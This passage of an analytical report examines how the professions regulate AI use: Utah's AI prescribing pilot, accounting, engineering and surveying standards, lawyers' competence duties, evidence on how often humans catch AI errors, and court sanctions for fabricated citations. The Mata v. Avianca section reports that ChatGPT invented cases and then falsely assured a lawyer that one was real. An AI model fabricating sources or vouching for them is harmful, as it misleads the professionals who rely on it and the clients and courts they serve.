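| 2 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | Up to 500 patients, eight weeks |
| 3 | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | No patient limit announced |

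To move up a stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

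Staging is a sensible design because it tests the AI on real cases while physicians can still stop its mistakes, but the protection depends on how many cases they review. Doctronic could originally leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of between one and two for each drug on its list. The state later required 250 in each group of medications. Even if physicians found no serious errors in a group's 250 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors for that group could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases.

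Sampling is weaker still. Suppose an AI issues 500 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. A random 10 percent sample would miss all five about 59 percent of the time, and would miss every error for three months in a row about 20 percent of the time. Sampling would probably expose a persistent fault eventually, but patients would be using the wrong treatment in the meantime. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it cannot catch a misdiagnosis when the prescribed cream is harmless but ineffective.

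Early results provide little evidence of how the AI performs without supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into that pilot, lists no serious safety incidents. Physicians and the AI had disagreed in some cases, but Doctronic rated none of these above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

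Utah relaxed the rules on who may make prescribing decisions but kept physicians liable. Every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, patients can still sue, and companies must either insure against AI-related malpractice or cover the cost themselves. In the third stage, however, the physician will never see most of the prescriptions issued in their name. The federation's 2024 report treats failing to apply human judgement to any AI output as a breach of professional duty. Utah's physicians can therefore take part in a state-authorised practice that goes against their profession's national guidance.

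Federal law may also limit what the state can authorise. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026) that a state can waive only its own requirements. The Nolla app may count as a medical device and so could need review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Accountants and auditors

Accountants had a head start because their international rule-maker was already revising its code. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes a code that national accountancy bodies use as the basis for their own. It published its first report on technology and ethics in 2020, consulted on draft changes in 2022 and issued the final text in April 2023. The board had designed the changes before ChatGPT was released, and most of them took effect two years after the release, in December 2024.

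The revised code covers technology in general, so its duties apply to chatbots and AI agents without further amendment. Accountants who rely on a system's output have to consider whether the system suits the purpose and whether they have the expertise to use and explain it. The code also tightens the rules on selling technology services to audit clients, since an auditor who installs a client's accounting software may end up checking their own work. Auditors still have to work out for themselves what adequate checking of a chatbot's answer would involve.

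In the UK, more specific advice came from the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates audit independently of the accountancy bodies. In June 2025, 31 months after ChatGPT's release, it published an example of an AI-enabled audit tool with guidance on documenting such tools. In March 2026, it published guidance on generative and agentic AI. According to *AI accountability in professional services* (McArdle and Benz, 2026), a law-firm briefing for insurers, this guidance sets out risks to audit quality and ways to reduce them. The audit firm remains responsible, and its staff have to use professional judgement before relying on AI output.

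The council issued its two pieces of guidance only nine months apart, and it addressed AI agents while they were still fairly new to audit firms. California's draft amendments for lawyers do not specifically cover agents. However, the council moved quickly partly because it chose to issue guidance, which is easy to produce, and neither document created a new auditing standard.

### Engineers and surveyors

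American engineers have addressed new technology case by case. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary body, has a Board of Ethical Review that publishes opinions on anonymised or hypothetical situations. In a 1990 case, the board accepted that engineers could put their professional seal on drawings made with computer-aided design software, provided they had directed and controlled the work. In 1998 it considered an engineer who had received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised to make designing and costing a construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, and concluded that the engineer could not ethically use the disc to offer services outside their competence.

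The board applied similar reasoning to AI in Case 24-02, from 2024. An engineer had used AI to write a report and prepare design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the designs only a high-level review, and the client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board faulted the engineer for failing to exercise "responsible charge", meaning direct control and personal supervision of engineering work, and for putting the client's private information into the AI system without permission. It did not object to the use of AI itself and saw no general duty to tell the client about it.

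These opinions are quick to apply because they extend a familiar principle to a new tool, and the facts show what careless checking looks like. But only state licensing boards can revoke an engineer's licence, and they don't have to follow the society's view.

British engineers had less guidance on AI. *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers* (McArdle and Benz, 2025) compared professional bodies in November 2025 and found that neither the Institution of Civil Engineers nor the Institution of Structural Engineers had a formal standard on AI. Both were still exploring the subject. The architects' professional body had published a report, which found that 59 percent of practices used AI, but its recommendations were advisory.

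The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) published a binding standard on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It took effect on 9 March 2026, 39 months after ChatGPT's release. McArdle and Benz call it the first binding global standard of its kind from a professional body. RICS members and regulated firms must have policies governing AI, keep a register of its risks, record the checks they make before adopting a tool, and tell clients when they use AI. Surveyors remain personally accountable for the results.

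The pace ratio for the surveyors' standard is between 3.3 and 6.5, using the same intervals as for lawyers. That is slow, but the requirements should remain fairly useful as AI changes because most of them concern how a firm manages it. For example, firms can add new risks to a risk register without a change to the standard. The standard took effect in March 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether firms maintain useful registers or fill them with standard phrases.

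### Computing without a licence

Computing is the profession closest to the development of AI, and it has the least power over its members. Nobody, including engineers at AI companies, needs a licence or membership of a society to write software for a living. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society in the field, can expel members who break its code of ethics, but they can carry on working.

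The ACM adopted a code in October 1992 and replaced it in June 2018. In those 25 years and eight months, the web, search engines, smartphones and social networks came into public use, and researchers developed the deep-learning methods behind current AI. Even if computing changed significantly only once every five years, the pace ratio would be about 5.

The wording of the old code partly explains the delay. Its drafters kept the principles broad and put the detail in accompanying guidelines, which they expected to revise more often, but the ACM left both in place. In 1999 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, jointly adopted a separate code for software engineers, which may have made a general revision seem less urgent. Probably more important, no licensing authority relied on the 1992 code to decide who could practise, so the ACM had no deadline to meet and an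 outdated principle rarely had consequences for anyone.

The ACM's 2018 code kept much of the 1992 text. Both codes require members to evaluate computer systems and their impacts thoroughly, including possible risks. The 2018 code adds that members should take extraordinary care with the risks of machine-learning systems. The ACM moved much faster on generative AI, publishing a separate set of principles in June 2023, but an AI company that ignored them would face no sanction from the ACM.

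Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and supporters hoped other states would follow. The ACM opposed licensing in 1999 because it believed that there was not yet agreement on what a competent software engineer should know, and that passing an exam would not make someone's programs more dependable. The IEEE Computer Society disagreed and helped develop a national licensing exam, which first ran in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it by 2018, and the national body that sets engineers' exams withdrew it in 2019.

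Candidates had little reason to take the software engineering licensing exam. Most states let engineers work on their employer's products without a licence, and most software developers are employees. Customers rarely asked for a licensed developer, and a licence gave no legal right to do work that others could not. Applicants also usually had to pass a general engineering exam on subjects that many programmers had never studied. The law generally requires a licensed engineer to approve a bridge's design, which creates demand for licences whether or not clients value them. Texas created a software licence but no comparable requirement for most software.

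The ACM's objection had some merit, since an exam based on the methods of 1998 might have certified knowledge that soon became obsolete. But medicine and structural engineering began licensing before their knowledge was settled, and they revised their exams as that knowledge improved. Software engineers gave up an institution that could have helped define competent practice when they rejected licensing until the field matured.

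### Why the dates differ

The table compares the main responses, with general technology rules marked separately because they also cover generative AI.

| Profession and technology | In use | First guidance | Binding standard | Latest revision or addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicine, telemedicine | By 2002 | 2002 | Varies by state | Model policy, April 2022 |
| US medicine, generative AI | November 2022 | AMA principles, November 2023 | Existing state rules; Utah's agreements cover named companies | FSMB report, April 2024 |
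| International accounting, technology generally | Before 2020 | Report, 2020 | December 2024, through national codes | Final text, April 2023 |
| UK audit, AI | November 2022 | June 2025 | No AI-specific standard | March 2026 |
| US engineering, AI | November 2022 | NSPE case, 2024 | Older state rules on responsible charge | NSPE case, 2024 |
| Surveying, AI | November 2022 | September 2025 | March 2026 | Same standard |
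| Computing, generative AI | November 2022 | ACM principles, June 2023 | No licence; the ACM code binds only members | Code revised June 2018 |

Central authority plausibly explains the surveyors' binding rule. RICS took six months to go from publishing its rule to enforcing it, while half the American states took more than four years to adopt the lawyers' technology clause. But a single authority can also be slow to act. The ACM had complete control of its code and did not revise it for a quarter of a century. The UK's doctors have one regulator and no separate AI standard, whereas the American federation got delegates from 70 boards to agree within 17 months. Centralisation therefore seems to speed up the adoption of a rule but do little to get a body to start work on one.

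Exposure to liability is consistent with how some of these professions responded. Surveyors, auditors and doctors can face expensive claims when their advice is wrong, and their professional bodies all insist that using AI does not transfer responsibility away from their members. Software companies commonly use contracts to limit what customers can recover, which helps to explain why computing never needed a standard that a court could apply. Structural engineers are the exception, because their British institution had no AI-specific guidance in November 2025 even though a mistake in their work can bring down a building. Fear of claims may even discourage specific rules, because claimants can cite a detailed standard against a professional.

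Insurers have a clearer interest in the detail. McArdle and Benz expect them to ask whether a firm has approved its AI tools, trained its staff, checked the outputs and kept records. Firms that can show this may find it easier to get cover, so insurers could give them a reason to follow guidance that a professional body cannot or will not enforce. Utah went further by making insurance or self-insurance a condition of its pilots. But the briefings advise insurers on using existing standards, and contain no evidence that insurers caused RICS or the Financial Reporting Council to act. Insurers seem more likely to help spread standards than to have influenced when professional bodies introduced them.

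Members' income is more closely tied to what professional bodies support than to how quickly they act. Physicians can charge for telemedicine visits, and the American Medical Association (AMA) campaigns to expand telemedicine and secure fair payment for it. The AMA's *Medical boards get guidance on setting rules for telemedicine* reports that Jack Resneck, then about to become the association's president, served on the federation's telemedicine group. AI refills, by contrast, could eliminate some paid visits. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physician groups, including the AMA, urged caution about the Utah pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026) pressed the medical board to defend physician oversight. Those positions protect physicians' work but also address real risks to patients, so the groups' opposition alone is not enough to establish their motive.

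Surveyors now have the most demanding AI standard of the group, even though automated valuation could reduce their fees. This suggests that threatened professions do not always delay. The standard lets surveyors use AI but keeps a surveyor accountable for each result, which may benefit clients and also preserves a reason to hire surveyors. Programmers face a similar threat from AI that writes code, but the ACM has no power to reserve programming work for its members.

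## Can a general duty of competence cover what detailed rules miss?

Slow revision matters less if the existing rules already cover a new tool. A lawyer who opened ChatGPT on the day of its release already had a duty to do competent work. The Alabama State Bar, in *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules*, argues that AI creates no new ethical duties and only places old ones in a new setting. Thomson Reuters' *Bench and bar, rebooted* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that drafters make conduct rules broad and durable so they do not need constant revision. If this is right, the years states took to adopt Comment 8, the clause on technology, may have done clients very little harm.

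### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A lawmaker decides the content of a rule in advance, while a judge or panel decides the content of a standard when reviewing what someone has already done. A posted speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. The duty of competence is also a standard, whereas "confirm that every case you cite exists" is a rule.

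Rules cost more to write, because the drafters have to investigate the subject first. Standards cost more to use, because everyone subject to one has to work out what it requires, and a tribunal may have to work it out again later. A rule is therefore the cheaper choice when:

extra cost of drafting the rule < number of times people apply it × cost saved each time

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which is another advantage of rules.

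Rapid change favours standards, because a detailed rule on a short-lived tool applies to fewer decisions before it goes out of date. But a large profession makes many decisions even in a short time. New York had 193,536 resident attorneys in 2025, according to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the state's court and bar documents on AI. A specific instruction that saved each of them one minute of working out what to do would save more than 3,200 hours in total. So even a short-lived rule can justify a lot of committee time, as long as it is correct and is issued while people still use the tool.

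A rule on checking citations easily passes this test because it applies to almost every court filing and does not depend on which AI model the lawyer uses, but a rule on how closely to watch a particular AI agent probably does not pass.

### The case for making less law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that rapid technological change does not call for rapid lawmaking. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and the general law of negligence, contract and consumer protection already provides remedies. Legislators who write a special law for each new tool have to guess how the tool will develop, and procedural burdens then make the law hard to update. Dickinson recommends that lawmakers default to general laws, accept how little they can foresee, let courts adapt existing principles case by case, and allow innovation until it demonstrably causes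 harm.

Dickinson's main warning comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the US Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet. Once computers were common at work, an employee who checked personal email against company policy had arguably "exceeded authorized access", which was a crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons.

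The example supports the warning about laws that outlive their purpose, but it fits poorly with the rest of the argument. The trouble came from a vague phrase, and the courts, which Dickinson relies on to adapt the law, disagreed about it for decades. Dickinson also acknowledges that Congress tried to make the 1976 Copyright Act technology-neutral, but that video recorders and streaming still led to disputes its drafters had not foreseen. General wording lasts longer, but someone still has to decide how it applies.

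Dickinson is writing about legislatures and government agencies, which can do more damage than a bar committee. A comment on a conduct rule, for example, cannot send anyone to prison. Waiting for harm is also a poor fit for professional work, because the client or patient suffers the first harm and often lacks the knowledge to notice it.

### How the duty reaches a new tool

In *AI and the solicitor's duty of competence*, Dimitrova gives a scenario that shows what the general duty requires in practice. A property team uses AI to review hundreds of leasehold documents. The tool misses a restrictive covenant (a limit on how the owner may use the property) in a scanned image in one of them, and the team finds out after the purchase has gone through.

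The duty of competence starts before a lawyer uses an AI system on legal work. In its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the State Bar of California expects lawyers to first develop a reasonable understanding of the system's capabilities, data sources and limitations. Before uploading documents, a lawyer needs to ask whether the tool can read text in scanned images. With an AI agent, the lawyer also needs to know when it may act without a prompt and which files it can open.

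Next the team has to judge whether the tool suits the task. A tool that summarises typed leases well may be useless on photographs of old ones. The team has to make this judgement even if an IT department has approved the tool. Williams points out that when New York's court system approves an AI tool for its staff, it is confirming that the tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any given task. Under California's guidance, lawyers should repeat the assessment periodically and when they put a system to new legal uses, because updates can change how it behaves.

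Third, the team has to find out what the vendor does with the client information in the leases. California's lawyers must not rely on general marketing assurances, and may need to consult an IT specialist. If the risk to confidentiality is material, they need the client's informed consent.

Somebody then has to check the output. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers may check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. But a team that tested the tool on 50 typed leases and found no mistakes could reasonably decide to check less, and then miss a mistake like the one with the scanned covenant.

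Supervision covers both people and software. A partner has to train the junior lawyers who run an AI tool and set a policy for its use. Under California's guidance, agents may not file documents or communicate with a court without a lawyer's review. For agents that interview potential clients, Oregon's state bar applied the existing duty to supervise nonlawyer assistants. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the bar reasoned that the lawyer must supervise the company providing the service, and it did not class the agent itself as an assistant.

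For the purposes of professional discipline, the solicitor is responsible for the missed covenant, not the software vendor. Doctors and engineers who use AI are in the same position under their own professions' advice.

A careful lawyer could have worked out all of these steps in November 2022, so the reply to the complaint about lag is strong. But the version of California's guidance that covers agents came 30 months after the first, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources* page. In the meantime, California lawyers using AI agents had the duty but had to work out most of what it required for themselves.

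### How much understanding is enough?

The duty requires a "reasonable" understanding, but nobody has established what counts as reasonable. Dimitrova worries that solicitors will learn the standard only when a tribunal judges them by it after a claim or complaint. Vagueness can also help a careless professional. A lawyer knows how burdensome more checking would have been and the disciplinary panel does not, so a lawyer who skimped can plausibly say that it would have been unreasonable to do more.

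Williams argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Published studies of legal AI measure only how often particular tools failed when they were tested. They found that general-purpose models answered 58 to 82 percent of case-law questions incorrectly and that specialist research products gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries. Those figures come from earlier tools and are a poor guide to the one a lawyer bought this year. The New York State Bar Association tells lawyers to vet their tools for reliability, but it has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

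Williams finds that institutions prescribe procedures, such as training, checklists and human review, in place of evidence. These procedures may achieve little. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing fabricated material. The policy did not specify how much verification that tool and task needed. New York's legal-aid organisations have been advised to measure their own error rates, but few have the staff to do so. In Kaplow's analysis, this is the weakness of standards, because thousands of people must each do the work of discovering the same thing.

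California's first draft would have removed the uncertainty by requiring lawyers to check every AI output. LawNext noted in *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) that the draft made no exception for routine or low-stakes work. The second draft's narrower duty to verify cited authorities seems better, because lawyers can actually check a citation.

### Can professionals catch the errors?

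Williams divides mistakes in AI drafts into errors of commission, which are on the page, and errors of omission, which are not. A lawyer can look up a fabricated case in a legal database, but finding an important case that the tool left out means doing the research again. Some errors of commission are also hard to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views, one participant described research tools that cite real cases for principles the cases do not contain. The text sounds reasonable, so only someone who reads the case will discover the problem.

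The best evidence on how well professionals catch errors comes from medicine, since no comparable measurements exist for lawyers. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The physicians could edit each draft before sending it, but they submitted 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with each error (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Yet 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of the time each (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026).

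Experience helps, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
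|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that specialists can abandon a judgement they are capable of making. They are not error rates for hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong. In another simulation, with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than decisions made without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which describes that study, also cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check, when the competence duty needs them to defer less.

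Human checking works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that it cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The task was probably easier, because clinicians remember what they said and a misheard word often looks wrong. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that among 141 UK general practitioners who used AI note-takers, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of their documentation. These doctors may be missing other errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the same notes.

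A vendor has an interest in that result, but it suggests that AI could help with checking. AI looks less promising for catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI reviewers on clinical notes and found that they failed specifically at noticing missing information. None of the five kinds of remedy it tried, including different prompts and repeated votes, made detection good enough to use.

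### What checking costs

AI saves a professional time only if:

prompting time + checking time < time to do the task unaided

Checking time here includes correcting mistakes. Suppose a lawyer needs 90 minutes to research and write a short memo. With AI, she spends 10 minutes on the prompt and 30 minutes reading the five cases it cites, so she saves 50 minutes. But if missing a relevant case would matter, she also has to search for any the AI left out. If that takes 45 minutes, she saves only five.

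Now suppose she asks an agent to look for restrictive covenants in 120 leases. At four minutes a lease, doing this herself would take 480 minutes, a full day. Briefing the agent takes 30 minutes. She is worried that the agent will miss a covenant, and she can check for that only by reading each lease herself, so a complete check also takes 480 minutes. She would spend 510 minutes in total, 30 more than without the agent.

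She could check a sample of the leases. Assume the agent has missed covenants in six of the 120. The table gives the average number of those six that would remain uncorrected, first if she spots every missed covenant in the leases she rereads, and then if she spots only one in three, the upper end of the physicians' range in the message study.

| Leases reread | Total minutes | Minutes saved | Bad leases left, perfect checker | Bad leases left, one in three caught |
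|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 450 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 at random | 78 | 402 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| All 120 | 510 | −30 | 0 | 4 |

Sampling 12 leases saves almost seven hours but removes hardly any errors. Its value is that it might warn her of a problem, and even that warning is unreliable. A random sample of 12 would include none of the six bad leases about 52 percent of the time. If she catches only one missed covenant in three, she would find no problems in the sample about 81 percent of the time.

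A larger sample is a reasonable compromise. If she rereads 47 leases, she has a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad one. That takes 218 minutes with the briefing and still saves more than four hours. If she found an error, though, she would have to read the rest and would lose most of that saving. Sampling also depends on having a fixed pile of similar items. Williams stresses that a generated document is a single piece of writing, so one accurate memo does not show that the next will be accurate. A lawyer also cannot safely check only one page in ten of a legal argument, because an early mistake may affect everything after it.

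These minutes are invented, but real results can be just as bad. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own. Note-taking looks more promising. In the studies that *For the record* reviews, a tool drafted the note for a 15-minute appointment in about a minute, and clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

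*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) expresses the problem for agents as a minimum checking time of c × E, where E is the size of the task and c is the checking time per unit of work. c falls as the person comes to trust the agent. If the task is ten times as large, the minimum checking time is also ten times as long unless c falls. Complete trust would bring c to zero, but the experience needed to learn how far to trust an agent also grows with the size of the task.

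*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that competition will push businesses to use work that nobody has checked, because the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. A law firm that rereads every lease will struggle to match the price of one that rereads only 12. The competence duty forbids the cheaper firm's approach only if 12 is too few to be reasonable, and no professional body has published how many leases a firm must reread.

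### Could competence require AI?

The 480-minute baseline is flawed because a lawyer reading 120 leases in a day will also miss some covenants. If an agent misses fewer, the lawyer's clients would be better off with its work even if she didn't check it. Under Comment 8, lawyers should keep up with the benefits of technology as well as its risks, and in 2024 a New York State Bar Association task force raised the possibility of a duty to use AI. AI vendors, who would gain from such a duty, have asked whether it is ethical not to use their tools. The duty could also develop gradually without a vote, because the malpractice standard follows professional custom.

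Trials in medicine show why a general duty of competence would be hard to apply. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half with a language model and half with conventional resources only. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving physicians the model made little difference to their scores, even though the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

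Later trials found larger benefits for physicians who used AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. These results support expecting physicians to at least consult AI on difficult diagnoses. But physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial. The trials used written cases, which leave out much of a doctor's job, including examining the patient and noticing what the patient has not mentioned, so they do not show that AI could replace the whole consultation.

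The duty to check AI's work becomes a problem when the AI is more accurate than the professional checking it. California's guidance forbids lawyers to delegate professional judgement to AI, and American medical boards give physicians similar advice. Both rest on the assumption that human review improves the result, but some of a less accurate reviewer's corrections will introduce errors. In such cases, a duty to consult AI would also conflict with a duty to overrule it whenever the professional disagrees.

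For such tasks, a competent professional would have to spend less effort second-guessing individual answers and more checking whether the tool has been properly tested on similar cases, whether it received the right information, and whether anything about the client is unusual. Few practitioners can run the necessary tests themselves, but a professional body could commission them, publish error rates for each task, and update the rates when the models change. It could also plant errors in AI drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, to measure how many its members catch, and use the results to set minimum sample sizes. The general duty could stay the same, but the figures that define what it requires in practice would need revising about as often as the tools change.

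## Are the duties enforced, and do they change behaviour?

Every lawyer knows that a case cited to a court has to exist, whereas nobody has settled how many leases a careful lawyer must reread. The duty to cite real cases is older than generative AI, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a lawyer has breached it. False citations are therefore a good test of whether the legal profession enforces its duties when a new tool makes them easy to neglect. The test is lenient, though, because most careless work is much harder to spot.

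### Mata v. Avianca

In early 2023, lawyers at a New York firm used ChatGPT to oppose the dismissal of an injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their brief cited at least six nonexistent decisions, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of court orders from the legal-data company Vaquill, recounts that one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was.

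When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the firm's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements after the problem came to light.

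The fine came less than seven months after ChatGPT's release and 13 months before the American Bar Association's opinion on generative AI. It was widely publicised. By June 2026, other courts had cited the decision at least 265 times, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### What the counts include

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 and added earlier cases. It covers decisions that discuss a party's use of AI more than in passing, generally where the court found or implied that the party had relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. Most entries involve fake citations, but false quotations and misdescribed cases count too. Some decisions contain only a warning.

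Most of the American entries concern people representing themselves, who owe no professional duty of competence, so the table shows lawyers separately. The totals come from *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), an article for the Maryland State Bar Association. The lawyer counts come from Vaquill (2026).

| Year | All US cases | US cases involving a lawyer |
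|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 by 27 July | 361 by 12 October |

The worldwide total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, but the quarterly figures were falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. The recent figures may rise because Charlotin is still finding decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem.

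It is less clear that American lawyers have improved. Langham counted 256 lawyer cases for 2026 by 27 July, and Vaquill counted 361 by 12 October. The database therefore gained about 1.4 lawyer cases a day between those dates, compared with 1.2 a day earlier in the year. Some of the additions were probably older decisions, and the two counts may classify entries differently, so these figures do not establish a rise. But the worldwide decline also includes cases involving people without lawyers, so it does not show that lawyers have improved.

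### Which lawyers appear in the cases

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study by Pfefferkorn, analysed 114 American cases from the database. The court orders date from June 2023 to 7 October 2025, and in each case the court or the opposing lawyers attributed errors in a lawyer's filing to AI or suspected that AI had caused them. Pfefferkorn read the orders and looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved several firms, so the sample contained 129 firms and government offices.

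Lawyers practising alone made up 50.4 percent of that number, and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5 percent. Only two of the firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56 percent of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31 percent. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool, and about half of those involved ChatGPT.

These shares do not establish that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because the shares also depend on how many AI-assisted court filings those firms write. If solo and small firms wrote 75 percent of such filings, they would have three times as many cases per filing as everyone else (90 ÷ 75 is three times 10 ÷ 25). If they wrote 90 percent, the rates would be equal. Pfefferkorn has no figure for this share, but describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so at least part of the result is expected.

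The sample also covers only errors that somebody noticed and a court discussed, and Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone. Even so, small firms' shortage of time and support is a plausible explanation. A lawyer without colleagues has nobody to read a brief before it goes to court, and may have only a limited subscription to a legal database, as the lawyers in *Mata* did.

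### Fines from judges, discipline from professional bodies

Judges have done most of the visible enforcement. Of the 19 matters in Vaquill's tracker, 18 came from ordinary courts and one from a lawyers' disciplinary judge, though the company selected the orders, so the proportion is only a rough guide. Judges are well placed to act because the false citation is in a document in front of them. They can fine lawyers, remove them from the case or bar them from appearing in that court. For example, a federal court in Alabama suspended one lawyer from practising before it for three months and ordered the lawyer and the firm to pay more than $47,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The court also referred the matter to the licensing authorities, because a suspension from one court does not take away a lawyer's licence.

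Most financial penalties are far smaller. Vaquill found 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000, and some payments were for the other side's legal fees rather than fines. The largest was $110,204.38, in an Oregon case where the judge also permanently dismissed the claims, so the lawyers' conduct harmed their clients too.

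A judge who wants action against a lawyer's licence can refer the lawyer to a disciplinary authority. Langham counted 59 such referrals in 2025, about 28 percent of that year's lawyer cases, and 21 in 2026 up to 27 July, about 8 percent. Langham describes a continuing crackdown, but the share of cases leading to a referral seems to have fallen, unless the 2026 records are less complete. The counts don't show what proportion of referrals led to discipline.

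In an early case, Colorado disciplined Zachariah Crabill, a lawyer who had filed a motion containing incorrect and fictitious cases from ChatGPT. He discovered the problem before the hearing but did not tell the court, and when the judge raised concerns he blamed a legal intern. In November 2023 the state's disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day. Crabill had to serve 90 days and would avoid the rest if he completed two years of probation.

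California reached a similar result in April 2026. Sepideh Ardestani admitted responsibility for a motion that cited non-existent decisions and misdescribed real ones. The State Bar Court, which hears discipline cases against California lawyers, approved a one-year suspension, of which she had to serve 30 days. She also had to pay $1,000, take courses and spend a year on probation, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. A federal court had already fined her $1,500. Ardestani denied that AI had caused the errors, but the bar could discipline her without proving that it had, because a false citation breaches a lawyer's duties whatever caused it.

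Around the same time, the State Bar's prosecutors charged two other lawyers with AI misuse. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports that, in another case, a State Bar judge refused to allow a lawyer accused of filing AI-invented citations into an alternative discipline programme and doubted there could be grounds for doing so.

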